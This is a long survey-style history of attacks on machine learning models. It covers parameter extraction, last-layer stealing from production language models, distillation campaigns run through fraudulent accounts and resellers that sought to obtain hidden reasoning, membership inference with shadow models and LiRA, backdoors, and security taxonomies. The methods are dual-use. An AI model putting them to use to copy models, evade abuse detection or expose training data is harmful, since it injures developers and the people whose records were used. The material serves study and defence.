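As researchers moved to larger networks, they had to decide what kind of copy they wanted. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) distinguishes accuracy, which is how often the copy gives the right answer, from fidelity, which is how often it gives the same answer as the original. Suppose the original labels 90 of 100 images correctly. A copy that makes the same ten mistakes has an accuracy of 90% and a fidelity of 100%. A copy that corrects five of those mistakes and otherwise agrees with the original scores 95% on both. A thief who wants a good product would prefer the second copy, while an attacker who wants to study the original's weaknesses would prefer the first.

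The most common approach is to train the copy on the original's answers, as in the label-only attacks of 2016. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* applies this approach to a model with several million parameters that had been trained on a billion images, and reduces the error rate of the attacker's own model by 10%. The approach cannot reach perfect fidelity, because training involves random choices and even small variations in a graphics processor's calculations are enough to produce a different model. A second attack, which calculates the parameters directly, produced a network that agreed with the original on every test input, but extending the attack to large networks remained an open problem.

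*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) credits Tramèr and colleagues with the first study of extraction for accuracy. This understates their work, because both of their error measures were based on agreement with the original model, and they copied logistic regressions exactly.

### One layer of a language model

In 2016, about one query per parameter was enough to copy small models. By the 2020s, companies were selling access to very large language models through APIs. At the same ratio, copying a model with 100 billion parameters would take more than 300 years at ten queries a second.

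Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, instead recovered only the last layer, which turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The length of the list, called the hidden dimension, is much smaller than the vocabulary, so the scores cannot vary independently. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains that an attacker with enough answers can use the resulting pattern to work out both the length of the list and the layer's weights, up to a change of coordinates. This ambiguity resembles the common factor that Lowd and Meek's attacker could not determine.

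For under $20, Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole last layer from two of OpenAI's older models, ada and babbage, and confirmed that their hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that extracting its last layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries. The attack recovered real parameters of commercial models, which OpenAI had kept secret. But a competitor could not run a chatbot on one layer, and the attack did not recover the parameters of the layers beneath it.

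### Distillation through the API

A competitor can build a similar product without the original model's parameters by collecting its answers and training a model of any design to produce similar ones. Developers call this distillation, and they routinely use it on their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes it as "a widely used and legitimate training method" but objects to competitors doing it without permission.

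Several US developers made that complaint in February 2026. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* cites an NBC News report that a single campaign had sent more than 100,000 requests to Google's Gemini. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a letter to a US congressional committee in which OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on its work. According to the letter, Chinese firms used third-party services to get around access restrictions.

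Anthropic published the most detailed account on 23 February. It said that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and its answer, with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The prompts concentrated on Claude's strengths, such as writing code and using software tools. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. BigML had argued in 2016 that selling predictions is profitable only if the seller keeps improving the model, but in this case the improvements were themselves a target.

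The numbers soon grew. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had told US senators it traced nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) listed distillation as one of seven areas of harm, alongside fraud and biological misuse. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), the report put Alibaba's total at more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, and Moonshot's at more than 23 million over the same months. DeepSeek's total was 12.1 million in two weeks of July. The September figure for Alibaba is about five times the June figure, although the periods overlap. The two figures may describe different campaigns, or Anthropic may have found more traffic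 later.

Some of these exchanges came from people who did not know they were using Claude. Infobae reports that Moonshot forwarded about 300,000 of its customers' queries to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as its own model's. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) adds that some of the exchanges in these campaigns contained sensitive information about individuals and large companies. If Anthropic is right, Moonshot disclosed its customers' private questions to a rival while trying to copy that rival's model.

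Much of this effort went into obtaining the model's reasoning. Many recent models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and their developers hide some or all of this text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an operation that began in early July and tried to extract such "protected reasoning" from the company's models. As in 2016, the operators used the model's ordinary interface, without breaking into a database or defeating encryption, but this time they manipulated it to obtain text that OpenAI meant to withhold. Hidden reasoning, much like confidence values, is useful to someone copying a model because it reveals more about how the model reached each answer.

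Nearly all of these figures come from the accusers, and outsiders cannot check them. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories "with high confidence" from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It also has an interest in the conclusion, because it has long supported export controls on advanced chips and the same post presents the campaigns as a further reason for them. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI supported the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six firms and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. China rejected the claims and threatened countermeasures, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

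Even accurate counts of the laboratories' queries would not measure how much their models improved. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company could not say precisely how large they were. In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues could compare each copied model with its original by giving both the same inputs. No one has published a comparable test for these models, and one would be hard to design because two good language models may give similar answers without either having learned from the other.

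The campaigns also led to large-scale use of BigML's two untested defences. Detection succeeded, but only after millions of exchanges. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them.

The law looks less helpful than BigML expected. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a trade secret's owner must have made reasonable efforts to keep it secret, while anyone with an account can see a model's ordinary answers. It thinks the case would be different if copiers could obtain complete hidden reasoning, which OpenAI says the operators it caught were trying to get. Developers can still rely on their terms of use, which forbid this kind of copying, but it is hard to enforce a contract against a company that hides behind resellers and false accounts. Critics also cited the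 developers' own conduct, and Computer Weekly notes that the same firms are accused of training on other people's work without permission.

People copying a model can also get its answers without querying it themselves. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign actors have been buying logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. A provider that watches its API for suspicious traffic would have little chance of noticing this, because the conversations come from ordinary customers.

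## Membership inference, 2016 and 2017

A shop or hospital that wanted a model from Google's or Amazon's prediction service had to upload its customers' or patients' records. Someone who copied the model with Tramèr and colleagues' methods would usually learn little about any one of these people. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (preprint October 2016, final version 2017), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues asked whether an outsider could tell from the model's outputs alone if a particular record had been in the training data. They called this membership inference.

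Membership inference is easiest to define as a game. Someone trains a model, then tosses a coin to decide whether to pick a record from the training set or a new one from the same population. The attacker receives the record with its correct label, may query the model, and then answers whether the record was in the training set. Random guessing is right half the time.

The attacker already has the whole record, so he learns only that the model's owner had it too, but this can still do harm. If a hospital trains a dosage model on patients with a certain disease, knowing that a patient was in the training set reveals that he has the disease. Homer and colleagues' DNA test raised the same worry about published averages, and Shokri and colleagues describe their own problem as essentially the same. Membership matters most when the training set has an entry condition that is not stated in the record.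 One of Shokri and colleagues' data sets, official records of hospital stays in Texas, is a weaker example. The records list causes of injury such as drug misuse and diagnoses such as schizophrenia, but an attacker who holds one already knows that the patient was in hospital.

Membership inference also avoids the main objection to model inversion, that the attacker may only be using a correlation that holds for the whole population. Shokri and colleagues accept this objection and measure only how much more a model reveals about people in its training data than about everyone else.

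### Shadow models

The attack works because models often behave differently on records they were trained on. A model might give the right class a confidence of 0.99 for a shopper in its training set and 0.6 for a similar shopper outside it. But the size of the difference varies from class to class, and the attacker can't measure it on the target because he doesn't know who is in the training set. Shokri and colleagues solved this by training imitations of the target, called shadow models, on data the attacker chooses.

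Their main experiment used the shopping histories of 197,324 people, each showing which of 600 products the person had bought. The group sorted the shoppers into 100 purchasing styles and used a Google service to train a model on 10,000 of the shoppers' records to predict a shopper's style. To attack this model, someone collects similar records and uploads some of them to the same service, which trains a shadow model. The attacker doesn't need to know which algorithm Google uses, because the service applies it automatically. The attacker repeats this with other selections of records until there are 20 shadow models.

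He then queries each shadow model with its own training records and an equal number of records from outside its training set. He labels the first set of answers "in" and the second "out", and uses them to train attack classifiers, one for each purchasing style. Each classifier takes the 100 probabilities in an answer and estimates the probability that the record was in the training set. Finally, the attacker sends the record he cares about to the target and passes the answer to the attack classifier for that shopper's style. Ateniese and colleagues had trained classifiers for a similar purpose in 2013, but those classifiers needed the target's parameters and inferred properties of the whole training set.

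Shokri and colleagues give three ways to obtain the shadow data. One is to use real records that resemble the target's training data, perhaps with errors. In a data set of places that people had visited in Bangkok, simulating errors by replacing 10% of the features with random values lowered the attack's precision from 67.8% to 66.6%, and replacing 20% lowered it to 61.3%. Another is for an attacker who has no real records but knows how common each feature is, such as the share of shoppers who buy milk, to generate artificial records by drawing each feature separately.

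If he has neither, he can use the target to find plausible records. He starts with a random shopper and repeatedly changes some of the purchases at random, keeping a change only if the target's confidence in the chosen style does not fall. He changes 128 purchases at a time at first, and halves that number after every ten failures in a row, to a minimum of 4. Once the chosen style has the target's highest confidence score, and that score is above 0.2, he may add the record to his collection. This took an average of 156 queries per record. The group made 30,000 records, so the queries would have cost about $2,340 at Google's lowest 2016 price. The method probably wouldn't work for detailed photographs, because there are too many possible images to search.

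| Source of the shadow data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Real records | 93.5% | 99.4% |
| How common each feature is | 79.5% | 99.1% |
| Queries to the target | 89.6% | 52.6% |

The paper's introduction gives the accuracy of the attack with data from the target as 90%, but that figure is its precision. The attack missed nearly half the members, so its accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members was about 73%. It did worst on styles with few training records, where the search could not find typical shoppers.

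### Results on Google and Amazon

The tests used equal numbers of members and non-members, so always answering "in" would give a precision of 50%. On the shopping data, the attack's median precision across the 100 styles was 94% against Google's model and 74% against Amazon's with default settings. When the group raised Amazon's limit on passes through the training data from 10 to 100 and changed another setting, the median rose to 84%. Recall was close to 100% in each case.

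The results varied much more between data sets. All the models in this table came from Google's service:

| Data | Classes | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 2 | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 98.4% | 92.8% | 51.7% |
| Purchases | 2 | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Purchases | 10 | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
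| Purchases | 20 | 100% | 78.1% | 59.0% |
| Purchases | 50 | 100% | 69.3% | 86.0% |
| Purchases | 100 | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Places visited | 30 | 100% | 67.3% | 67.8% |
| Texas hospital stays | 100 | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |

The hospital model predicted a patient's main procedure. The paper's introduction reports an accuracy of "over 70%" for the attack on this model, which is higher than the overall precision in the table. Precision did exceed 70% for half of the procedures, and 85% for more than 20 of them. Membership in the training data was therefore much easier to infer for some patients than the overall figure suggests.

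A model is overfitted when it does much better on its training records than on new ones, because it has learned details of those records that don't apply to anyone else. The purchase models show a connection between overfitting and leakage, since the gap in accuracy and the attack's precision both grow with the number of classes. More classes also give the attacker more probabilities to examine in each answer. But overfitting doesn't explain all of the leakage. The model of places visited had about the same gap as the purchase models with 50 and 100 classes, yet leaked far less. Amazon's model with 100 passes had a gap of almost 50 points and leaked less than Google's model, which had a gap of 34.

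Shokri and colleagues tested several defences on neural networks they had trained themselves. One was regularisation, a standard remedy for overfitting that penalises large parameters during training. The table gives the attacker's accuracy, where random guessing would score 50%.

| Defence | Purchases: model | Purchases: attack | Hospital: model | Hospital: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 92% | 55% | 83% |
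| Return only the three likeliest classes | 66% | 92% | 55% | 83% |
| Round probabilities to one decimal | 66% | 89% | 55% | 81% |
| Return only the label | 66% | 66% | 55% | 73% |
| Moderate regularisation | 72% | 77% | 56% | 66% |
| Strong regularisation | 63% | 53% | 35% | 52% |

Rounding the model's confidence scores had defeated the black-box attack on faces in 2015, but it did little to prevent membership inference. Moderate regularisation made the models more accurate and the attack less accurate. Strong regularisation almost stopped the attack, but it severely reduced the hospital model's accuracy. Google's customers could not have used regularisation at either level, because the service gave them no control over training. Shokri and colleagues argue that the providers should have warned customers of the risk.

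Even when the model returned only a label, without probabilities, its output revealed some information about membership. On the purchase data, the shadow attack achieved a precision of about 60% with labels alone. An attacker could have done as well without shadow models by guessing that a record was in the training data whenever the model labeled it correctly. This rule would have a precision of about 60% for a model that is right about nearly all of its training records and 66% of new ones.

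### Membership advantage

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, worked out exactly how much this simple rule reveals. They measure an attack by its membership advantage:

Adv = P("in" | record from the training set) − P("in" | fresh record)

The attacker's advantage is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. It is 0 for an attacker who guesses at random and 1 for one who is always right. If the attacker answers "in" exactly when the model's label is correct, the true-positive rate is the model's accuracy on training records and the false-positive rate is its accuracy on new ones, so the advantage is the difference between the two accuracies. For Google's purchase model with 100 classes, it is 0.999 − 0.659 = 0.34.

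The theorem also covers models whose errors vary in size. If the loss (a measure of how wrong a prediction is) cannot exceed B, the attacker answers "out" with probability loss/B. The attacker's advantage is then the generalisation gap divided by B, where the gap is the average loss on new records minus the average loss on training records.

Any model that does worse on new records than on its training records therefore reveals something about membership. An attacker can achieve an advantage at least equal to this gap, and a better attack can achieve much more. Shokri and colleagues' attack on the same Google model had an advantage of about 0.92, calculated from its precision and recall.

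Yeom and colleagues also tested an attack that sends one query and compares the model's loss on the record with its average training loss, which developers often publish. Its precision was 87.4% on a set of small photographs in 100 classes, 69.4% on a similar set with ten classes, and 50.5% on handwritten digits. Shokri and colleagues had reported over 99%, 72% to 74%, and 51.7% on the same datasets, using up to 100 shadow models. The groups trained different target models, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that an attacker with few resources can obtain much of the same information about membership.

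Models can also leak whose records they were trained on without overfitting. Yeom and colleagues describe a dishonest supplier of training software that uses a secret key to turn each training record into an extra input with a meaningless label. The software trains the model on these pairs along with the real data. An accomplice with the key can compute the extra input for any person and check whether the model returns the matching label. Ordinary users would notice almost nothing. In tests, image recognition networks stored these extra labels with little loss of accuracy.

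Differential privacy limits every such attack, however clever. Yeom and colleagues prove that if the training algorithm is ε-differentially private, then

Adv ≤ e^ε − 1

With ε = 0.1 the advantage cannot exceed about 0.105, so an attacker who wrongly accuses 20% of non-members can find at most 30.5% of members. The bound reaches 1, the largest possible advantage, at ε ≈ 0.69 and is uninformative for larger ε. Shokri and colleagues had called differentially private models secure against their attack "by construction", which is true only for small ε. In the simulated warfarin trial, private dosing models helped patients only at ε of 20 or more.

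The figure of about 0.03 for the warfarin attack is based on the same paper's definition of advantage in attribute inference. Yeom and colleagues show that any such advantage gives an equal advantage in membership inference. An attacker who already knows a patient's genotype can run the inversion attack and conclude that the patient was in the training data if its output matches the real genotype. The part of model inversion that the critics accepted as a leak can therefore also be used to infer membership.

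### When few candidates are members

Tests with equal numbers of members and non-members make an attack look more useful than it may be in practice. Suppose an attack finds 80% of members and wrongly flags 20% of non-members. Among 500 members and 500 non-members, it flags 400 and 100 people respectively, so 80% of its accusations are right. If only 100 of 10,000 candidates are members, it flags 80 members and 1,980 others, and only about 4% of its accusations are right. The general formula is

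precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

where π is the share of candidates who are members, and TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Shokri and colleagues' best result suffers in the same way. A precision of 93.5% on equal groups implies a false-positive rate of about 7%, and if 1% of candidates were members, the precision would fall to about 13%.

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, a 2021 preprint that appeared at a conference in 2022, Carlini, Chien and colleagues argued that researchers should stop judging attacks by average accuracy. They compared two hypothetical attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about the rest. The other is right 50.05% of the time about each user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first violates anybody's privacy. Membership advantage is also an average,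 so it doesn't distinguish between them either.

Carlini and colleagues trained an image recognition model and attacked it with the simplest method, which treats a low loss as a sign that an image was in the training set. The attack was right 60% of the time. But of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack ranked as most likely to be members, only 48% were members. All of the 1% with the highest loss were non-members. The attack was good at identifying non-members, which is rarely what an attacker wants to do.

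Their own attack, LiRA (Likelihood Ratio Attack), accounts for the fact that some records are easier to classify than others. A model may be very confident about a clear photograph of a ship even if the photograph was not in its training data. The attacker therefore trains many shadow models, half of them with the record in question and half without it. The attacker converts each model's confidence p in the correct class to ln(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out values close to 1, fits one bell curve to the results from each half, and compares how likely the target model's confidence is under each curve.

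Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target gives two photographs a confidence of 0.996, which is about 5.5 on the new scale, and that every curve has a standard deviation of 1. The simple attack would treat the two photographs alike. For an unusual photograph, the shadow models average 6 if they trained on it and 3 if they did not, so the target's score is about 20 times as likely for a member as for a non-member. For an easy photograph, the averages are 6 and 5.8, and the ratio is 0.92, which is almost no evidence either way.

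Carlini and colleagues re-scored the older attacks on models trained with the two collections of small photographs. Each cell gives the result for ten classes, then for 100:

| Attack | Average accuracy | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Members found at 0.001% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeom and colleagues | 59.4%, 78.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 59.6%, 74.5% | 0.3%, 1.6% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
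| LiRA | 63.8%, 82.6% | 8.4%, 27.6% | 2.2%, 11.2% |

LiRA found only 2.2% of members, but its false positives were rare. If 10,000 out of a million candidates were members, it would flag about 220 of them and only about ten other people, so 96% of those flagged would be members. The attack requires a lot of computing. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for these tests, although each took only about six minutes to train. They also considered the purchase and hospital data too simple to support general conclusions about privacy, which is a reason for caution about the most striking results of 2016.

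According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), researchers still widely regard LiRA as the best black-box attack at very low false-positive rates. White-box attacks are only slightly better, because the strongest single clue to membership is the loss on a record, which an attacker can calculate from a confidence value.

### Language models

Large language models are harder targets. Developers usually train them on each document only once, among billions of others, so one document has little effect on the model. Training a shadow model of comparable size is also too expensive for most attackers. Researchers looked for attacks that needed no shadow models, such as measuring how well the model predicts the words of a document. Some of these attacks appeared to work well, with an AUC of about 0.8. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen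 member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is chance.

Many of these results came from flawed test sets. Researchers rarely knew exactly what a commercial model had trained on, so they treated documents from before its training cutoff as members and later documents as non-members. The two groups therefore differed in more than membership. For example, an article that mentions an election held after the cutoff can be identified as a non-member without consulting the model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Das and colleagues built classifiers that had no access to the target model but still beat the published attacks on several such test sets. When members and non-members came from the same source, most attacks did little better than chance.

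That left open whether the attacks were too weak or the models revealed too little. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tried to settle this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025) by running LiRA with a large amount of computation. They trained more than 4,000 language models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a larger collection of web text, so members and non-members did not differ in date or subject.

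For models trained on a single pass through a typical amount of text, the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every size, falling from 0.699 at 85 million parameters to 0.553 at about a billion. But when Hayes and colleagues kept the amount of text fixed, larger models leaked more. Repetition also increased the risk. One model had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass through its data and 0.744 after two passes through half as much.

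Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training set, 713 were members. Half of all the candidate texts in this experiment were members. If only 1% had been, about 2.4% of the top-rated texts would have been members. Hayes and colleagues also tried to make the model reproduce the members that LiRA had correctly identified. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success, so an attack can identify a training text that the model is unlikely to reproduce.

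### Membership as evidence

Authors and publishers have a different use for these attacks, which might prove that a developer trained on their work. Banaei and colleagues tested this under nearly ideal conditions in October 2026. The Allen Institute for AI had published its billion-parameter language model OLMo 2 1B, along with the training data and the order in which it was used. The group repeated a late stage of the training, covering 50 billion tokens, and replaced a small part of the text with their own documents.

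They had arranged these documents in 7,814 pairs of similar subject, length and difficulty. A coin toss determined which document in each pair went into the training data. The institute's original model served as a comparison, since it had been trained on the same text except for the replacements. The attack measures how much more probable a document is under the new model than under the original.

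The attack had an AUC of 0.767 when distinguishing documents that appeared once in the training data from documents that did not appear in it. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, it found only 3.8% of members. A refined score with a separate threshold for each type of source found 31.4%. These results depended on a perfect comparison model, which no real attacker would have. Attacks without any comparison model had AUCs within 0.07 of chance. Repetition again made a large difference, and somewhere between four and eight copies of a document were enough for the attack to find most members at the same false-positive rate.

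Collections are easier to detect than single documents. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 matched pairs, each consisting of a document from the collection and a similar one the developer never used, would give an 80% chance of showing at the 5% significance level that the developer had trained on the collection. With a more realistic comparison model, the public version from before the late training stage, it would take 87 pairs. A newspaper could easily supply thousands of its own articles, but if it publishes everything online, it may have difficulty finding similar ones that it knows the developer never used.

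A document can also score high when the model was not trained on it. In the same experiment, arXiv papers in physics, mathematics and other fields became more probable even if the group had never added them to the training data, because the model had been trained on similar papers. This effect was larger than the effect of training on the paper itself. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) adds that standard tests cannot distinguish training on the claimant's own version from training on a reprint or a long quotation. It concludes that a positive score from the model alone is not valid proof of an individual copyright or licensing claim.

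Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, add that a developer accused of copying has an incentive to make such tests fail, and that a judge usually cannot check the result against the training data. They consider membership inference insufficient on its own. The evidence supports them for single documents, though a test on a large, well-matched collection could still strengthen a case that has other support. They note that the court in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a dispute over the use of books for training, relied entirely on documents and the company's own admissions and considered no technical analysis of the model.

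## Taxonomies make room for confidentiality, 2016 to 2018

*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) listed membership inference, model inversion and model extraction in one table, a few weeks after Shokri and colleagues released their preprint on membership inference. The title stands for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey that security researchers write to organize scattered research. Papernot and McDaniel had also worked on the substitute-model attack against MetaMind. Their survey started from the whole security triad, including confidentiality, which the Berkeley group had left out.

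### Four properties in two pairs

They define an attack on confidentiality as one that tries to expose the model's structure or parameters, "which may be highly valuable intellectual property", or its training data. An attack on integrity makes the model produce outputs the attacker chooses. An attack on availability keeps people from getting meaningful outputs or using the system at all.

Unlike the Berkeley group's version, this definition of integrity does not need a harmful class, so it covers a traffic-sign model that mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign. It also covers false positives in a face recognition system, an example that Papernot and colleagues give. (A false positive there admits the wrong person, whereas in a spam filter it blocks a legitimate message.)

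They then add privacy as a fourth property, because exposed training data can harm the people it describes, such as patients. They had already put training data under confidentiality, so a leaked patient record violates both properties. Leaked parameters violate only confidentiality, unless they reveal something about a patient.

Papernot and colleagues see a "duality" among the four properties. They pair confidentiality with privacy because attacks on either one extract information about the model or its training data, and integrity with availability because attacks on either one work through the model's outputs. An attacker who alters a traffic sign so that a self-driving car accelerates violates integrity. If he uses the same technique to make the car stop on a highway, he also blocks traffic, which is a denial of service.

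Pairing the properties makes it easy to treat two as one. Shortly after naming four properties, Papernot and colleagues omit confidentiality when they write that machine learning systems face three types of risk, to integrity, availability and privacy.

### A table of attacks on finished models

Papernot and colleagues sorted published attacks on trained models into a table, with rows for the attacker's knowledge and access and columns for the attacker's goal. The version below gives the number of papers in the two integrity columns and lists the individual papers in the three privacy columns.

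| Knowledge of the model | Access to inputs and outputs | Access to training data | Integrity: any wrong answer | Integrity: a chosen wrong answer | Privacy: membership | Privacy: training data extraction | Privacy: model extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Full | No | 3 | 3 | – | Ateniese and colleagues | – |
| White-box | Through the pipeline only | No | 3 | 1 | – | – | – |
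| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | No | 1 | – | Shokri and colleagues | Fredrikson and colleagues (2014) | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Black-box | Inputs only | Yes | 3 | – | – | – | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Black-box | Inputs only | No | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| Black-box | Through the pipeline only | No | 1 | – | – | – | – |

"Inputs only" seems to mean that the attacker sees labels but no probabilities, since the papers in those rows include the attack on MetaMind, which could not have worked without labels. An attacker who works "through the pipeline" can change only the physical object or raw file that the system later converts into features. In one such attack, a person wears glasses with a pattern printed on the frames, and a face recognition model misidentifies the wearer as somebody else.

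Some papers appear in more than one cell. Altogether, the table lists 13 papers on integrity and four on privacy. These counts reflect what researchers had published by 2016 and are weak evidence of which attacks do more harm.

The column for model extraction is under the heading "Privacy", and no heading mentions confidentiality. This conflicts with the definition a few pages earlier, which counts exposing a model's parameters as an attack on confidentiality. Papernot and colleagues justify the placement on the grounds that models memorise some of their training data, so a stolen model may expose people. Tramèr and colleagues' kernel models support this argument because they store training examples. Their exact copies of ordinary logistic regressions support it much less, since the weights usually reveal little about any one person.

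Neither paper in the column for training data extraction extracts a training record. Ateniese and colleagues inferred a property of the whole training set, and Fredrikson and colleagues guessed a patient's genotype from his dose. "Model inversion" would have been a more accurate heading for the genotype attack, and Papernot and colleagues themselves cite McSherry's objection to it.

Tramèr and colleagues appear twice in the table because they copied models both with and without confidence values. In the text, however, Papernot and colleagues write that the approach "does not scale" when the attacker loses the probabilities. The table fits the evidence better, since the label-only attacks took more queries but were still practical. It is less accurate about training data, because the row assumes access to that data and those attacks used random and computed inputs instead.

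The table's black-box row for attackers who possess training data also conflicts with the definition of white-box access. Papernot and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker has some information about the model or its original training data. By that definition, a bank that uploads its loan records to Amazon would be a white-box attacker against its own model, even though it cannot see the model's parameters.

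Most of the empty privacy cells have an explanation. Someone with white-box access has no need to extract the model. For membership and training data, Papernot and colleagues thought black-box attacks were more realistic, and few researchers had tried anything else. But the cell for extraction through the pipeline could have had an entry, since Tramèr and colleagues copied models on Amazon even though Amazon binned the inputs. The table also has no place for the number of queries, although in the text Papernot and colleagues describe it, along with how much information each answer contains, as a key measure for comparing attacks.

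### Whom the owner trusts

When Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues revised *SoK* for a conference in 2018, they added a trust model that distinguishes data owners, system builders, users and outsiders. In their example, an organisation owns the data for a face recognition system, a software vendor built the system, and the organisation's staff use it to log in. Whoever assesses the system has to decide whether to trust each group fully, partly or not at all.

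These decisions now separate confidentiality from privacy. A model owner who does not trust the model's users needs to keep the model confidential. Users who do not trust the owner may want to keep their data confidential from the owner, or to protect its privacy against other users.

A patient could encrypt a scan in a form that a diagnostic model can process without decrypting it. Papernot and colleagues count this as confidentiality because it hides the scan from the company that runs the model. The encryption would not stop another customer from testing whether an older scan of the same patient was in the training set. To prevent that, the company would need a method such as differential privacy.

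The trust model helps designers choose a defence by identifying which group they are guarding against. But it also makes an attack's category depend on who carries it out. Obtaining a patient's data violates confidentiality if the attacker runs the service, and privacy if the attacker is another customer. The category cannot be determined from a description of the technique alone, so the distinction is hard to use in a table of published attacks.

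That may be why Papernot and colleagues changed the text more than the table. In 2016 they described collecting evidence about a model as "reconnaissance" and referred readers to the discussion of privacy. In 2018 they called it a confidentiality attack and said that an attacker who extracts parameters targets the model's confidentiality. The table still lists model extraction under "Privacy".

The revised table has more entries, with 15 papers on integrity and six on privacy. The additions include the 2015 model inversion paper and LOGAN, a 2017 membership inference attack on image generators. LOGAN tests whether an image was in the training data by using the confidence of the discriminator, the half of a generative adversarial network that classifies images as real or generated.

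Both versions treat the theft of secrets during training as an ordinary access control problem. Papernot and colleagues argue that the risk at that stage depends on who can access the computers that hold the data and the model, whether or not anyone uses machine learning. This is reasonable for an intruder who copies a hospital's files, because the harm would be the same if the hospital had never trained a model.

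It does not cover an attacker who alters training so that the finished model will leak data, such as the dishonest software supplier that Yeom and colleagues described in 2017. Access control would not stop this supplier, because the customer runs the software willingly. The 2018 version of *SoK* mentions that an untrusted supplier could tamper with the learning algorithm, but not that the supplier might do this to steal data.

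### Goal, knowledge and capability

Biggio and Roli built on the Berkeley taxonomy instead of starting again from the triad. Their 2018 survey develops an earlier framework from *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017), which first appeared in a journal in April 2014. The framework describes an attacker by goal, knowledge of the system and capability to change data, and derives the attacker's best strategy from these.

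Biggio and colleagues already included privacy among the attacker's goals in 2014. In their example, an attacker wants the biometric trait, such as a fingerprint, of a particular person enrolled in a recognition system. He sends samples to the system and reads the labels it returns, aiming to obtain the trait with as few queries as possible. They call this a targeted privacy violation, a combination that Huang and colleagues had not discussed. They also list feedback from the classifier as a separate part of the attacker's knowledge, alongside the training data, the features, the algorithm and the parameters.

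The rest of the framework deals with errors. Biggio and colleagues define security evaluation as measuring how far an attack degrades a classifier's performance, and a system that leaked every fingerprint would perform as well as before. They also describe exploratory attacks as using knowledge of the trained classifier "to cause misclassifications", but stealing a fingerprint causes none, at least until the thief uses it to impersonate its owner.

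By 2018 Biggio and Roli had widened the privacy goal to obtaining private information about "the system, its users or data". The 2011 definition had mentioned only the system's users. The wider goal also covers a company's model, as part of the system, and people who never used the system but whose records were in the training set. Biggio and Roli no longer listed feedback as a separate item of the attacker's knowledge, and mentioned it only when describing gray-box and black-box attackers.

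Their summary table has just six cells:

| Data the attacker can change | Integrity | Availability | Privacy / confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | Evasion | – | Model extraction and model inversion |
| Training data | Poisoning that allows later intrusions, such as backdoors | Poisoning that causes as many errors as possible | – |

A backdoor is a hidden trigger. For example, a model with a backdoor might read stop signs correctly but mistake those with a certain sticker for speed-limit signs.

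Misclassifications now violate integrity if the system continues to operate normally, and availability if it doesn't. The third column covers "querying strategies" that reveal confidential information about the model or its users. Biggio and Roli write that an attacker with little knowledge can use these strategies to learn more about the target, but they do not discuss such attacks in detail.

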